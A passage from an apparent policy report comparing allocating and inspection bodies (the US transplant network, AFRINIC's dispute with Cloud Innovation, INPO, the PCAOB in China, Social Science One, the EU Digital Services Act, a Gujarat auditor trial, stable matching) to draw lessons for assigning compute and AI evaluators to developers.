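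Medicare may itself have encouraged the practice. The agency that runs Medicare also gives the network its power, but under a 2020 rule it grades procurement organisations on how many donors they find and how many organs are transplanted, not on whether they follow the list. Those with the worst grades can lose their certification, so an organisation worried about its grade has a reason to call a surgeon who will accept a kidney within the hour. The timing fits, but the network also widened the area over which it shares kidneys in 2021, which made the lists longer and more complicated, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals in the same years.

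The rules were also ambiguous. Hooper Lundy calls the skipped lists "permissible deviations" from the standard method. The network was stricter in an August 2025 notice, which appears in The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025). The notice defines allocation out of sequence as a departure from the match run that is inconsistent with network policy.

#### The government steps in

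The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the part of the health department that oversees the network, ordered the notice. Later that month the department launched a public dashboard to track skipped patients. HRSA's *Sample allocation compliance report* shows how officials can now examine a single procurement organisation, with counts of the organs it allocated in and out of sequence and what became of them. Concern about the skipping had also halted work on continuous distribution, the single-score system already in use for lungs, according to *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* (Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues, 2025).

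The government was meanwhile breaking up UNOS's monopoly, for reasons beyond skipped patients. McDermott+ (2024), a health consultancy, described an outdated computer system that still relied on manual entry and could crash for hours. Congress passed the Securing the US OPTN Act in 2023 so that HRSA could divide the work among several contractors. In August 2024 the network's board became a separate corporation from UNOS, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *HRSA Modernizes Nation's Organ Transplant System, Ends Current Contract Monopoly*. HRSA's *A Year in Review* describes the independent, elected board that followed in 2025 as a way to reduce conflicts of interest. Until then, UNOS had largely governed the network as well as running it for the government.

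UNOS lost its work on patient safety and support for the network's committees on 29 December 2025, according to HRSA's *Continuity of Patient Safety Activities for the OPTN*. HRSA promised to keep the safety work going, but it did not give the compliance work to a new contractor until May 2026, when it awarded General Dynamics Information Technology a contract of up to a year for $8.6 million (HRSA, 2026). It made a separate award for policymaking support in July. UNOS complained that its own new contract gave it no authority to help whoever took over.

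The matching system was harder to move, so the government could remove UNOS from almost every job except producing the list. McDermott+ notes that UNOS privately owns the technology, so a new contractor might have to build a replacement from scratch. In December 2025, more than two years after Congress voted to end the monopoly, HRSA extended UNOS's contract without competition. HRSA's federal notice, *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN)* (2025), cites "unusual and compelling urgency". According to UNOS (2026), the extension has four optional three-month periods and ends no later than 29 December 2026.

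### Internet addresses in Africa

A computer network needs numerical addresses so that traffic can reach it. The older system, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, which proved too few. The newer system, IPv6, allows far more, but much of the internet still depends on IPv4, so companies buy and lease IPv4 addresses for considerable sums.

Five regional registries allocate IP addresses and record who holds them, according to Madory's *Concerns Grow As AFRINIC's Funds Are Frozen Over IPv4 Dispute*. The registries are non-profit companies. The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC), a Mauritian company, has served Africa and the Indian Ocean since 2005. It started late and has only ever held about 2% of IPv4 addresses, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group.

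AFRINIC allocates IP addresses by need. A network applies, shows how many addresses it needs, and signs a service agreement. Under the terms summarised in CircleID's *China and the Geopolitics of Africa's 6.2 Million IPv4 Addresses*, the addresses are not property, the member may use them only within the need it has demonstrated, and a member in breach may have to return them. CircleID's *Africa Is Not a Digital Quarry* points out that the American and European registries also deny that members own their addresses.

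AFRINIC can delete a member's entry from its registry, but it cannot switch off the member's addresses. Each network announces its addresses to neighbouring networks, whose operators decide whether to carry its traffic. Many operators check the registries' records first, because the internet would work badly if two companies claimed the same addresses. Those operators may stop carrying a member's traffic if AFRINIC deletes its entry. The penalty therefore depends on thousands of companies around the world that have no duty to AFRINIC.

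#### The dispute with Cloud Innovation

Between 2013 and 2016, AFRINIC gave four blocks totaling 6,291,456 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company owned by the entrepreneur Lu Heng. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* gives the exact figure. At an illustrative price of $20 each, the addresses would be worth about $126 million.

In 2020 AFRINIC concluded that Cloud Innovation was breaching its agreement. According to allAfrica's *Reconstitution urgente d'un conseil d'administration pour Afrinic Ltd*, AFRINIC asked for an explanation that June, did not receive one, and began formal steps to enforce the contract in March 2021. ARIN, the American registry, later supported AFRINIC publicly. In *AFRINIC And The Stability Of The Internet Number Registry System* (2021), ARIN drew on its own dealings with Lu and concluded from routing data that networks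 outside Africa were using the overwhelming majority of the addresses. Cloud Innovation denies any breach, and the courts have not settled the question.

Lu also objects more generally that registries have great power over a valuable resource while their contracts limit their liability if they misuse it. *Africa Is Not a Digital Quarry* concedes that the contracts limit liability but answers that members agreed to terms under which they own nothing. Whether or not Lu's company broke the rules, his objection identifies a weakness in the registries' claim to legitimacy, since a member that could lose its whole business has good reason to want a remedy if the registry makes a mistake.

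Cloud Innovation obtained a temporary order against AFRINIC from a court in Mauritius. AFRINIC won a judgment on 7 July 2021 and ended the company's membership, but Cloud Innovation appealed. On 15 July, AFRINIC promised the court that it would follow the earlier order until the appeal was over, and it restored the membership that night. Eight days later, a judge provisionally froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts as security for Cloud Innovation's damages claim. The freeze lasted twelve weeks. On 15 October, AFRINIC's chief executive announced that the court had declared it void, in a message that Tinka passed on to other network operators (Tinka, 2021, *Update on legal case*).

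AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists 59 proceedings up to October 2023, and Cloud Innovation brought more than half of them. One claim was for $1.8 billion. Another application sought to seize all 6.9 million unused addresses AFRINIC still had for the rest of the continent, but the court set it aside within four days. Many of the other applications also failed or lapsed, but Cloud Innovation did not need to win most of them, because another injunction in December 2021 was enough to keep the addresses out of AFRINIC's reach while the arguments continued.

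#### Receivership and two elections

The litigation also made it difficult for AFRINIC to hold elections, and it lost the power to govern itself as directors' terms ran out. According to the Supreme Court of Mauritius' *African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd v Cloud Innovation Ltd & Anor* (2024), by September 2023 AFRINIC had no chief executive and only four directors, one fewer than its bylaws required for a board meeting. Cloud Innovation asked for a receiver, an official who takes charge of a company and protects its assets. AFRINIC's lawyers tried to oppose this, but the judge excluded them because AFRINIC had no functioning board to instruct them. She appointed the receiver the next day and told him to organise an election within six months.

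AFRINIC appealed through a director whose three-year term had expired ten days earlier. The appeal court dismissed the case more than a year later, in October 2024, and gave the receiver two months to fill the board, but voting did not begin until June 2025, under a different receiver.

By then the main question was who would control the new board. Mauritian officials had recorded Cloud Innovation as a "registered member" of AFRINIC, which under company law gave it rights that ordinary address holders lack, such as a say in appointing directors. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates internet names and numbers and recognises the regional registries, asked the court to have the nominating committee replaced. The judge held that ICANN had no standing to ask, but she had the receiver tell members that the registration was a mistake, so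 both sides claimed victory, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025). The Internet Governance Project considered ICANN's intervention an overreach.

On 23 June 2025 the organisers suspended voting in the election after somebody presented a forged document authorising a vote on a member's behalf, and the receiver annulled the result. ICANN's chief executive responded with a letter, *Concerning Allegations Regarding AFRINIC's Board of Directors' Election* (Lindqvist, 2025), in which he wrote that several members had reported similar problems. He threatened a formal review of whether AFRINIC still met the conditions for recognition. He also suggested that every registry deposit copies of its records with a trusted outsider, to protect the register if the company running it failed.

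Cloud Innovation then asked the court to wind up AFRINIC. *AFRINIC update for stakeholders* (2025), published by ISPA, an association of South African internet providers, dates the first reports of this request to 11 July. A week later the Mauritian government, which had left most of the dispute to the courts, made AFRINIC a "declared company", a status that opens a business to official inspection. *AfriNIC news* reproduces the notice. The court gave the receiver until 30 September to hold another election. This one succeeded, and AFRINIC announced eight new directors in September.

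#### AFRINIC in 2026

The dispute continued even with a working board in place. The receiver applied in October 2025 to be released, but he was still acting a year later. In May 2026 the court allowed ICANN to join the winding-up case (AFRINIC, 2026). ICANN wanted to keep the court from treating addresses as assets a liquidator could distribute, according to Head Topics' *ICANN Joins Legal Action to Protect AFRINIC's Role*. After a company affiliated with Cloud Innovation advertised a leasing service, the court also issued an interim order against claims that it had approved the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses. Cloud Innovation replied that the order was not a final judgment and did not decide whether leasing was lawful.

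In October 2026 Cloud Innovation reappeared on Mauritius's official register as a member of AFRINIC. The company relies on a court order of 11 June 2025, while AFRINIC relies on the judge's oral ruling eight days later that Cloud Innovation was only a resource member, meaning a holder of addresses. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that the receiver has demanded the entry's removal. The petition to wind up AFRINIC may return to court in February 2027, but CircleID got that date from an unnamed judge and found no published order to confirm it.

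Meanwhile, AFRINIC continues to operate. It held a policy meeting in Cape Town in November 2026, according to ITWeb's *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*, and networks still use its register. But it has not recovered the addresses it tried to reclaim more than five years ago.

### Borrowed power and the case of compute

The transplant network and AFRINIC both rely on others for the power to punish. The transplant network relies on a payer that can ruin a hospital, so hospitals have little choice about joining. AFRINIC relies on network operators, who want a reliable register and care little whether Cloud Innovation kept to its contract. The operators might well have followed AFRINIC if it had permanently deleted the company's entry, but the courts prevented that. The contract that gave AFRINIC the right to reclaim the addresses also gave Cloud Innovation grounds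 to sue.

People in both fields also took the need for these bodies for granted. Few surgeons think the country should do without a national list, and few network engineers want to do without a register. Yet procurement organisations passed over patients in almost a fifth of transplants, and a member with perhaps $126 million at stake fought its registry for years.

AFRINIC's history shows that one determined member can paralyse an allocator that depends on contracts, but it doesn't show that this is likely. The other four registries use similar contracts, and none has gone into receivership. AFRINIC was unusually weak, with a history of internal corruption and a board that could not meet once it had lost a few directors. The transplant network has lasted about forty years with Medicare's backing, but there is no American network without that backing to compare it with, so we can't infer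 from its survival how many hospitals would have followed the list without it.

Unlike kidneys and IPv4 addresses, most of the compute that a body would want to allocate is already controlled by the leading AI developers, so the body could not withhold it. A patient with kidney failure has no spare kidney, and a company cannot make its own IPv4 addresses. The body also could not make a developer's compute useless by striking the developer off a list. An address loses much of its value when other networks stop recognising its holder, but a data centre can train a model whether or not anyone recognises its owner's right to do so.

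Rented compute is closer to the transplant case. A cloud company, like a procurement organisation, would hold the resource while an outside body told it whom to serve. It would also have reasons to skip the list, such as a large customer that needs machines immediately. The outside body would need its own way to check who had received the compute, since procurement organisations' own codes hid some of the skipped patients.

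Audits are more like addresses, because an audit certificate, like an entry in a register, has only the value that others give it. Withdrawing one could hurt a developer if insurers and government buyers honoured the decision. But a developer with billions of dollars in contracts at stake could afford many more lawyers than Cloud Innovation, and it would probably ask a court to block the withdrawal before any insurer acted on it.

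## Case histories of bodies that depend on granted access

Organ networks and internet registries at least keep the lists that everybody consults. Inspectors start with less leverage, because the records, machines and staff they want to examine belong to someone else. American nuclear operators let in inspectors from an institute they had set up. Chinese authorities kept American audit inspectors out for more than 15 years. Facebook promised data to academics, then delivered it late and incomplete. The outcomes depended largely on who else could penalize a refusal.

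### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at one another's plants. INPO was private and could not license reactors or shut them down. Those powers belonged to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency.

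INPO works through peer inspections by teams of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities. A team visits a plant, watches operators and maintenance crews at work, and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. It presents its findings to the utility's senior executives at an "exit meeting". INPO also gives the plant a confidential overall rating, from 1 for the best plants to 5 for the worst.

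The public does not see the ratings, but INPO told the chief executives how their plants compared at their annual meeting. An executive with a bad plant had to face peers who knew about it. Those peers had a practical reason to care, since another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the regulator against every reactor in the country.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, named for that shared danger, draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe the appalling state of nuclear safety before the Three Mile Island accident and INPO's emergence as a powerful force for change. The book's publisher calls the success of this self-regulation surprising. It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and operators were gaining experience.

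#### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO's most famous confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a confidential letter to the utility's board in January 1988. The utility's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC at INPO's request, and the NRC's copy was later released under freedom-of-information law.

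INPO's inspectors found declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, earlier than normal, and gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", then wrote again because management had been so defensive at the exit meeting. In April 1986 he went to Philadelphia to complain privately about an error with the control rods, which regulate the reactor. The NRC was worried too, and its chairman met the chief executive that November.

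None of this was enough, and on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the control room more professional. They had told management without success before going to the regulator.

INPO had inspected the plant in October 1986 and improved its rating from 5 to 4. The utility later heard allegations that nearly all the control room operators had been asleep or inattentive at some time in the months before the shutdown. Inspectors on short, announced visits may not see how people behave overnight, but the engineers were there on every shift.

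INPO's access also had limits. In December 1987 an industry panel advising the utility asked it to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation. The utility refused, but offered to let one panel member look at them in January. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and argued that a safety organisation had an "inherent right" to the facts. After a long conversation, the utility agreed to let one INPO manager read the records at its headquarters.

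The manager found seven inches of interview records with no written summary or conclusions. Interviewees had described rubber-band fights, video games and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Pate concluded that things had been worse than management had told INPO.

INPO could not punish the utility for any of this, so Pate went to people who could. He had already briefed a committee of the board in August 1987, bypassing the executives. His January letter blamed senior management and complained that operators had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had answered for the problems. He asked the utility to send copies to all its directors, as well as to the plant's co-owners, the NRC and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned jointly by the utilities.

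The company that insured Philadelphia Electric's reactors had required the utility in 1984, as a condition of cover, to have INPO send the insurer every evaluation report. The insurer would therefore see a bad rating even if the utility hid it from the public.

In his covering letter, Austin accepted full responsibility for the company's failures but also claimed that Pate's letter raised "no new substantive issues". He and the chief executive left in 1988, and the plant did not restart until 1989. INPO's letter clearly added to the pressure, but the most important penalty came from the NRC, whose orders had already kept the reactors idle for months. INPO mostly raised the chance that a backer would act (π in the compliance condition from repeated-game theory) by telling directors, insurers and officials what it knew.

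#### Secrecy and public trust

The obvious objection to INPO is that it asked people to trust inspections they could not read about. In 1986, people living near Peach Bottom could not have learned that the industry's own inspectors had put the plant in the lowest category. This secrecy is particularly hard to defend because the companies INPO inspects also fund it.

INPO answered that operators would say less if their words might end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A federal appeals court gave this argument some weight in 1992, when it allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, had sued for the reports. The majority reasoned that the government would receive less information if it could not keep such reports private.

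Confidentiality probably made people more candid with INPO, but it did not guarantee candour, since the utility at Peach Bottom withheld the worst facts from INPO as well. INPO's confidentiality was tolerable largely because a public regulator, the NRC, also inspected the plants. But POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), a campaign group's report, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If that was even partly true, INPO's secrecy was a bigger problem, because the public had less reason to rely on the NRC.

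An AI body could keep its technical reports private, as INPO does, but publish its ratings, or at least disclose when a developer has refused access. That would give outsiders some evidence to judge by without exposing every conversation.

Peer inspection would be harder to copy. Most American utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by lending an expert to another utility. AI developers compete directly, and an inspector from one would see a rival's secrets. An accident at one developer could bring restrictions on all, as in the nuclear industry, but each may still hope to gain from a competitor's embarrassment in the meantime.

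### American audit inspectors in China

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had far more legal power than INPO, but for years that power was of little use in China. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to oversee the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The board selects some of a firm's audits, reads the working papers and questions the auditors, and it can fine the firm or expel it from the market. Some people now propose a similar overseer for AI auditors.

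The PCAOB inspects accounting firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, because foreign companies that list in New York often use an auditor in their home country. American law required auditors in China to open their files, but the Chinese authorities insisted that the auditors could do so only under a cooperative agreement. According to PCAOB (2021), the authorities then persistently took positions that kept such agreements from being finalised or fully carried out.

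The board could in principle have expelled the Chinese audit firms, but that would have left their clients without an accepted audit and hurt the clients' American shareholders, much as expelling a hospital from the transplant network would hurt its patients. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong had signed the audit reports of 191 listed companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion.

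#### The threat to delist

Congress made the threat more credible with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. The act required the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority was preventing complete inspections. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, companies that used the affected auditors after such a finding had to make certain disclosures in their annual reports. After three consecutive years, the act required the SEC to ban trading in their shares.

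The penalty was still severe and fell on companies and shareholders who did not control the files, but officials now had much less discretion to delay it. Chinese authorities could also estimate when it would take effect, because in December 2021 the PCAOB made its first finding that it lacked access.

They signed an agreement with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022. PCAOB (2022) lists the three conditions that the board had set for complete access:

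- It alone chooses the firms, audits and potential violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors see complete working papers and can keep whatever information they need.
- It can interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

The board tested the signed agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, where they inspected eight audits by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The inspectors deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned enterprises. They added one audit after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork, and they had the documents handed over in two batches to test whether the authorities would meet both deadlines.

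The PCAOB reported that Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing, and it withdrew its finding of no access on 15 December 2022. Sherry (2022) notes that the board had never before had complete access in China. *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022) calls it concerning that "routine compliance" had taken more than 15 years and an act of Congress.

The PCAOB credits the delisting law for the agreement, and the timing supports that view. The board's powers over accounting firms had been much the same since 2002, but the agreement came eight months after the first formal finding under the new law. China may have had other reasons to settle, including its companies' need for foreign capital. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies had also announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which made the agreement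 less risky for Beijing. But the sudden change is hard to explain without the threat of delisting.

#### Keeping the access

The threat of delisting remained after the agreement. The PCAOB reserved the right to reverse its finding at any time, and that same month Congress shortened the delisting period from three years to two, which Sherry reports an SEC commissioner had urged. With access, inspectors could find bad audits and punish the auditors. PCAOB's *All International Updates* records the first inspection reports on Chinese firms in May 2023 and $7.9 million in fines for three firms and four individuals that November.

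According to PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, the board currently has no finding of obstruction in effect. Its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai in October 2026. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) calls his trip the first to mainland China by a head of the board. He also met China's securities regulator and a deputy finance minister. PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* lists a separate visit to Hong Kong that month.

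The access is still somewhat fragile. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that Washington has been examining the agreement more closely, and Caixin identifies continued full access as the key to cooperation. If American officials decided to delist Chinese companies for reasons unrelated to access, Beijing would lose much of its incentive to keep the files open, because compliance would no longer protect the companies from delisting.

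The board's three conditions would make a good test of access to an AI developer. An arrangement like OpenAI's with Apollo Research, in which the developer selects the staff who may speak to the evaluator, would fail it. But a private allocating body could copy the conditions much more easily than the penalty, because it cannot bar a developer from a stock market.

### Academics and Facebook's data

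Social Science One came closer to allocating access than INPO or the PCAOB did, because it, rather than Facebook, was to choose which outsiders would study the company. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford launched it in April 2018, weeks after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook wanted to rebuild its reputation, and academics wanted to know how the platform affected elections.

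King and Persily tried to solve a common problem with company research. If a company grants access to academics one by one, it can favor those unlikely to embarrass it. If it opens everything, it may violate its users' privacy and reveal trade secrets. Their solution divided the work between two groups of academics.

A small commission would sign confidentiality agreements, learn what data Facebook held, and agree with the company on what others could study. In return, its members gave up the right to publish from the data themselves. Other researchers would propose projects, and the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, would organise peer review. A group of foundations paid for the work. Facebook contributed no money to the research and had no right to approve the results before publication.

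In April 2019 Social Science One announced the first dozen projects it had selected, with more than 60 researchers at 30 institutions. But it could not give them all the data it had promised, because Facebook had not yet produced it.

Facebook blamed the difficulty of protecting users' privacy, which was a serious problem. American regulators fined the company $5 billion over privacy in July 2019, and European law restricted what it could share. Facebook and the academics settled on differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out what a particular person did. Applying it to data on this scale was new and slow. The commission could see that the work was hard, but it had no way to make Facebook assign more engineers to it.

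#### The funders' deadline

In August 2019 the foundations told Facebook that they would begin to wind down their support unless it provided the full data by 30 September. Facebook missed the deadline. Researchers had some data by then, including information on political advertising, but not the main dataset they had designed their projects around.

The foundations were paying the academics, so withdrawing the money after the deadline would hurt the academics first. Facebook would get some bad publicity, but it would lose no revenue and would no longer have to do the expensive work of preparing data. A donor that stops funding AI evaluators because a developer has refused them access would likewise put little pressure on the developer, unless the developer also wanted something from the donor.

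Facebook released the main dataset in February 2020. It covered about 38 million web addresses that people had shared on the platform, with noisy counts of how many users had seen, clicked on or shared them. The release suggests that a company may eventually provide data even when no law requires it.

In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the data had left out about half of its American users. The missing users were those whose political leanings the company could not estimate, so the omission could seriously distort research on politics. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, had noticed that the figures did not match Facebook's published report on popular content. Facebook apologised and called the omission a technical error.

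Nobody has shown that the error was deliberate, but researchers had relied on the data for a year and a half. They discovered the problem only because Facebook had released another set of figures that they could compare with the data. An allocating body that sent evaluators to an AI developer would face the same risk if the developer prepared all the evidence. The PCAOB's inspectors were in a stronger position because they could read the original working papers and question the people who wrote them.

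### A legal route to platform data

The European Union has since replaced some of this goodwill with a legal duty. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It gives approved academics, called vetted researchers, access to internal data for research on "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health.

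A researcher applies to a national regulator. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that the data are necessary and will be secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.

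The regulator then sends the platform a formal request with a deadline. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it does not have the data or if giving access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must also propose another way to meet the request. The regulator decides whether to accept them, so a platform can no longer refuse access just by saying that the data are too sensitive. The European Commission can fine a platform that breaks the act up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

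This route resembles Social Science One, except that a government backs it. Outsiders still have to meet academic standards, but a public official approves them and the company cannot veto the choice. The act became law in 2022, but the detailed rules for vetted researchers did not take effect until 29 October 2025.

A separate part of Article 40 covers public data, such as posts that anyone can read. Researchers can ask the platform for this data directly, without a regulator's approval. On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the act, charging X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for obstructing researchers who wanted public data, using misleading blue check marks and keeping a poor archive of advertisements. The Commission had announced its preliminary view of the same breaches in July 2024, almost 17 months earlier.

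Meta and TikTok had received similar preliminary findings about public data in October 2025. X challenged its fine in the EU's General Court in early 2026. American officials also attacked the fine as censorship, and the State Department soon barred several Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the act. A foreign government that objects to enforcement can therefore make it harder, even when the law is clear.

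The fine is good evidence that the Commission will punish a platform for keeping researchers out, but weaker evidence about internal data, where a company can argue much more strongly from trade secrets and privacy. For an allocating body, the most useful feature of Article 40 may be the order of the decisions. The regulator first decides who is qualified and what access is proportionate, and the company can object only after that, on limited grounds.

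### When governments do the auditing

Governments might find it simpler to inspect companies themselves than to give inspectors so much help. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine auditing regimes to find out when governments do the inspecting. They looked mainly at the United States but also covered the EU's audits of large online platforms. The other cases included civil aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio devices, medical software and listed companies' accounts.

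The study divided an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded whether public or private bodies did each part. It then rated the conditions in each industry with rough numerical proxies. For example, it estimated uncertainty about risk from the length of the relevant international standards and the share still under development. It estimated the rarity of auditors' skills from salaries, and market concentration from an index of how much revenue goes to the largest firms.

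Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the auditor needed sensitive information, and checking a company's claims was expensive. They also did more in concentrated industries, which have fewer companies to visit. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three parts of the audit. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors, because there are too many devices for officials to examine each one and a faulty one does relatively little harm.

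Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most sensitive tests of advanced AI, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. With public oversight, private auditors could handle most governance and security checks, as well as tests that need only a model's answers. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees. They also mention auditors appointed by a public body as a suitable alternative for critical audits, which is the closest their scheme comes to a government-backed allocating body.

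The comparison describes what governments do. Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how effective the regimes were or establish that the industry conditions caused the differences between them. Following an economic theory of governance, they assume that an audit works well when the auditor's characteristics suit the conditions. The pattern is suggestive at best, because there are only nine cases and the ratings rest on proxies such as the number of news search results. History and politics could also explain why one agency does its own inspections and another relies on private firms.

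They also leave out what happens after an audit, including publication and enforcement. This is a serious gap for anyone asking whether a private body could manage without a government. The official who judges cybersecurity at a nuclear plant works for a regulator that can close the plant, so the comparison cannot separate the value of having a public official judge from the value of the power to close the plant.

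## Experiments and surveys on assigned auditors, allocation rules and accepted authority

Unlike a comparison of industries, a field experiment can change who chooses the auditor without changing the regulator's powers. Economists began one in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009.

### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required plants that are likely to pollute heavily to send the state regulator an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but three visits and the laboratory work cost nearer 40,000 at a typical plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

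Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on an alternative. Their sample was the 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly chose 233 for a new scheme and left the other 240 under the old one. The new scheme made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
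- A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised, paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks earned more than those whose readings did not.

The researchers also had the colleges recheck some plants under the old scheme, where the auditors had not expected a recheck. These auditors had reported airborne dust over the legal limit at only 7% of plants, but the colleges found it over the limit at 59%. The auditors reported 73% of dust readings as just under the limit, but only 19% of the true readings fell there. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old scheme falsely showed compliance.

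The new scheme reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. 39% of dust readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants it was assigned to than at plants that hired it, so the incentives mattered, not just the honesty of individual auditors. AI evaluators face a similar pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

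#### Why the plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution measurements at the plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new scheme, mostly because of cleaner waste water. On one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants under the old scheme account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

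The proportion of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, cut their pollution most. The regulator could close a plant or have its electricity and water cut off, and in the year before the trial it had disconnected about one in ten of the plants in the sample. Plants with readings slightly over the limit had less to fear and cut their pollution less. The new auditors made the reports more honest, but the plants seem to have responded to what they thought the regulator would do with those reports.

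The trial provides much less evidence on how to get companies to accept an audit at all. Plants had a legal duty to submit an audit, yet around 30% in each group submitted none in a typical year. Some disputed that the rule applied to them, some had closed, and others risked a penalty. Assigning the auditor made no statistically clear difference to how many complied. A private body that assigned evaluators to AI developers would start without even a legal duty on developers to be audited.

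#### Copying the scheme for AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. A plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody rechecks the readings, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency will get more work if plants still choose their auditors, even with some rechecking. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

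Central payment might be the easiest part to copy, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Rechecking the audits would be harder to copy. The engineering colleges that did the rechecks were plentiful, and they audited a different class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. There are only a handful of qualified AI evaluators, so the rechecker would often be a competitor or former colleague of the original evaluator. The developer would also have to admit a second team.

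Deciding what counts as an accurate report would also be difficult. A second team can check a chimney reading by sampling the same chimney ten days later, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous even if neither was lenient. An embedded evaluator also relies on employees to explain what the company is doing, whereas an auditor measuring waste water needs little help from the plant's staff. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in the Jefferson Public Radio article that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment merely satisfies a legal requirement.

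### Allocations that nobody wants to undo

Plants in Gujarat could not refuse their assigned auditor, but an allocating body without legal power needs both sides to accept an assignment. Economists who study matching have found that they will if the allocation is stable. An allocation is stable if no party would rather have no partner, and no two parties would both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

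In a simple example, a body assigns two evaluators, Ash and Birch, to two developers, North and South. Both evaluators would rather work at North, which has the more capable models, and both developers would rather have Ash. If the body sends Ash to South and Birch to North, the allocation is unstable because Ash and North have good reason to ignore the body and deal with each other directly.

Now suppose the body sends Ash to North and Birch to South. Birch would still prefer North, but North would not give up Ash for Birch. South would still prefer Ash, but Ash would not leave North. The allocation is stable because neither Birch nor South can find a partner willing to switch.

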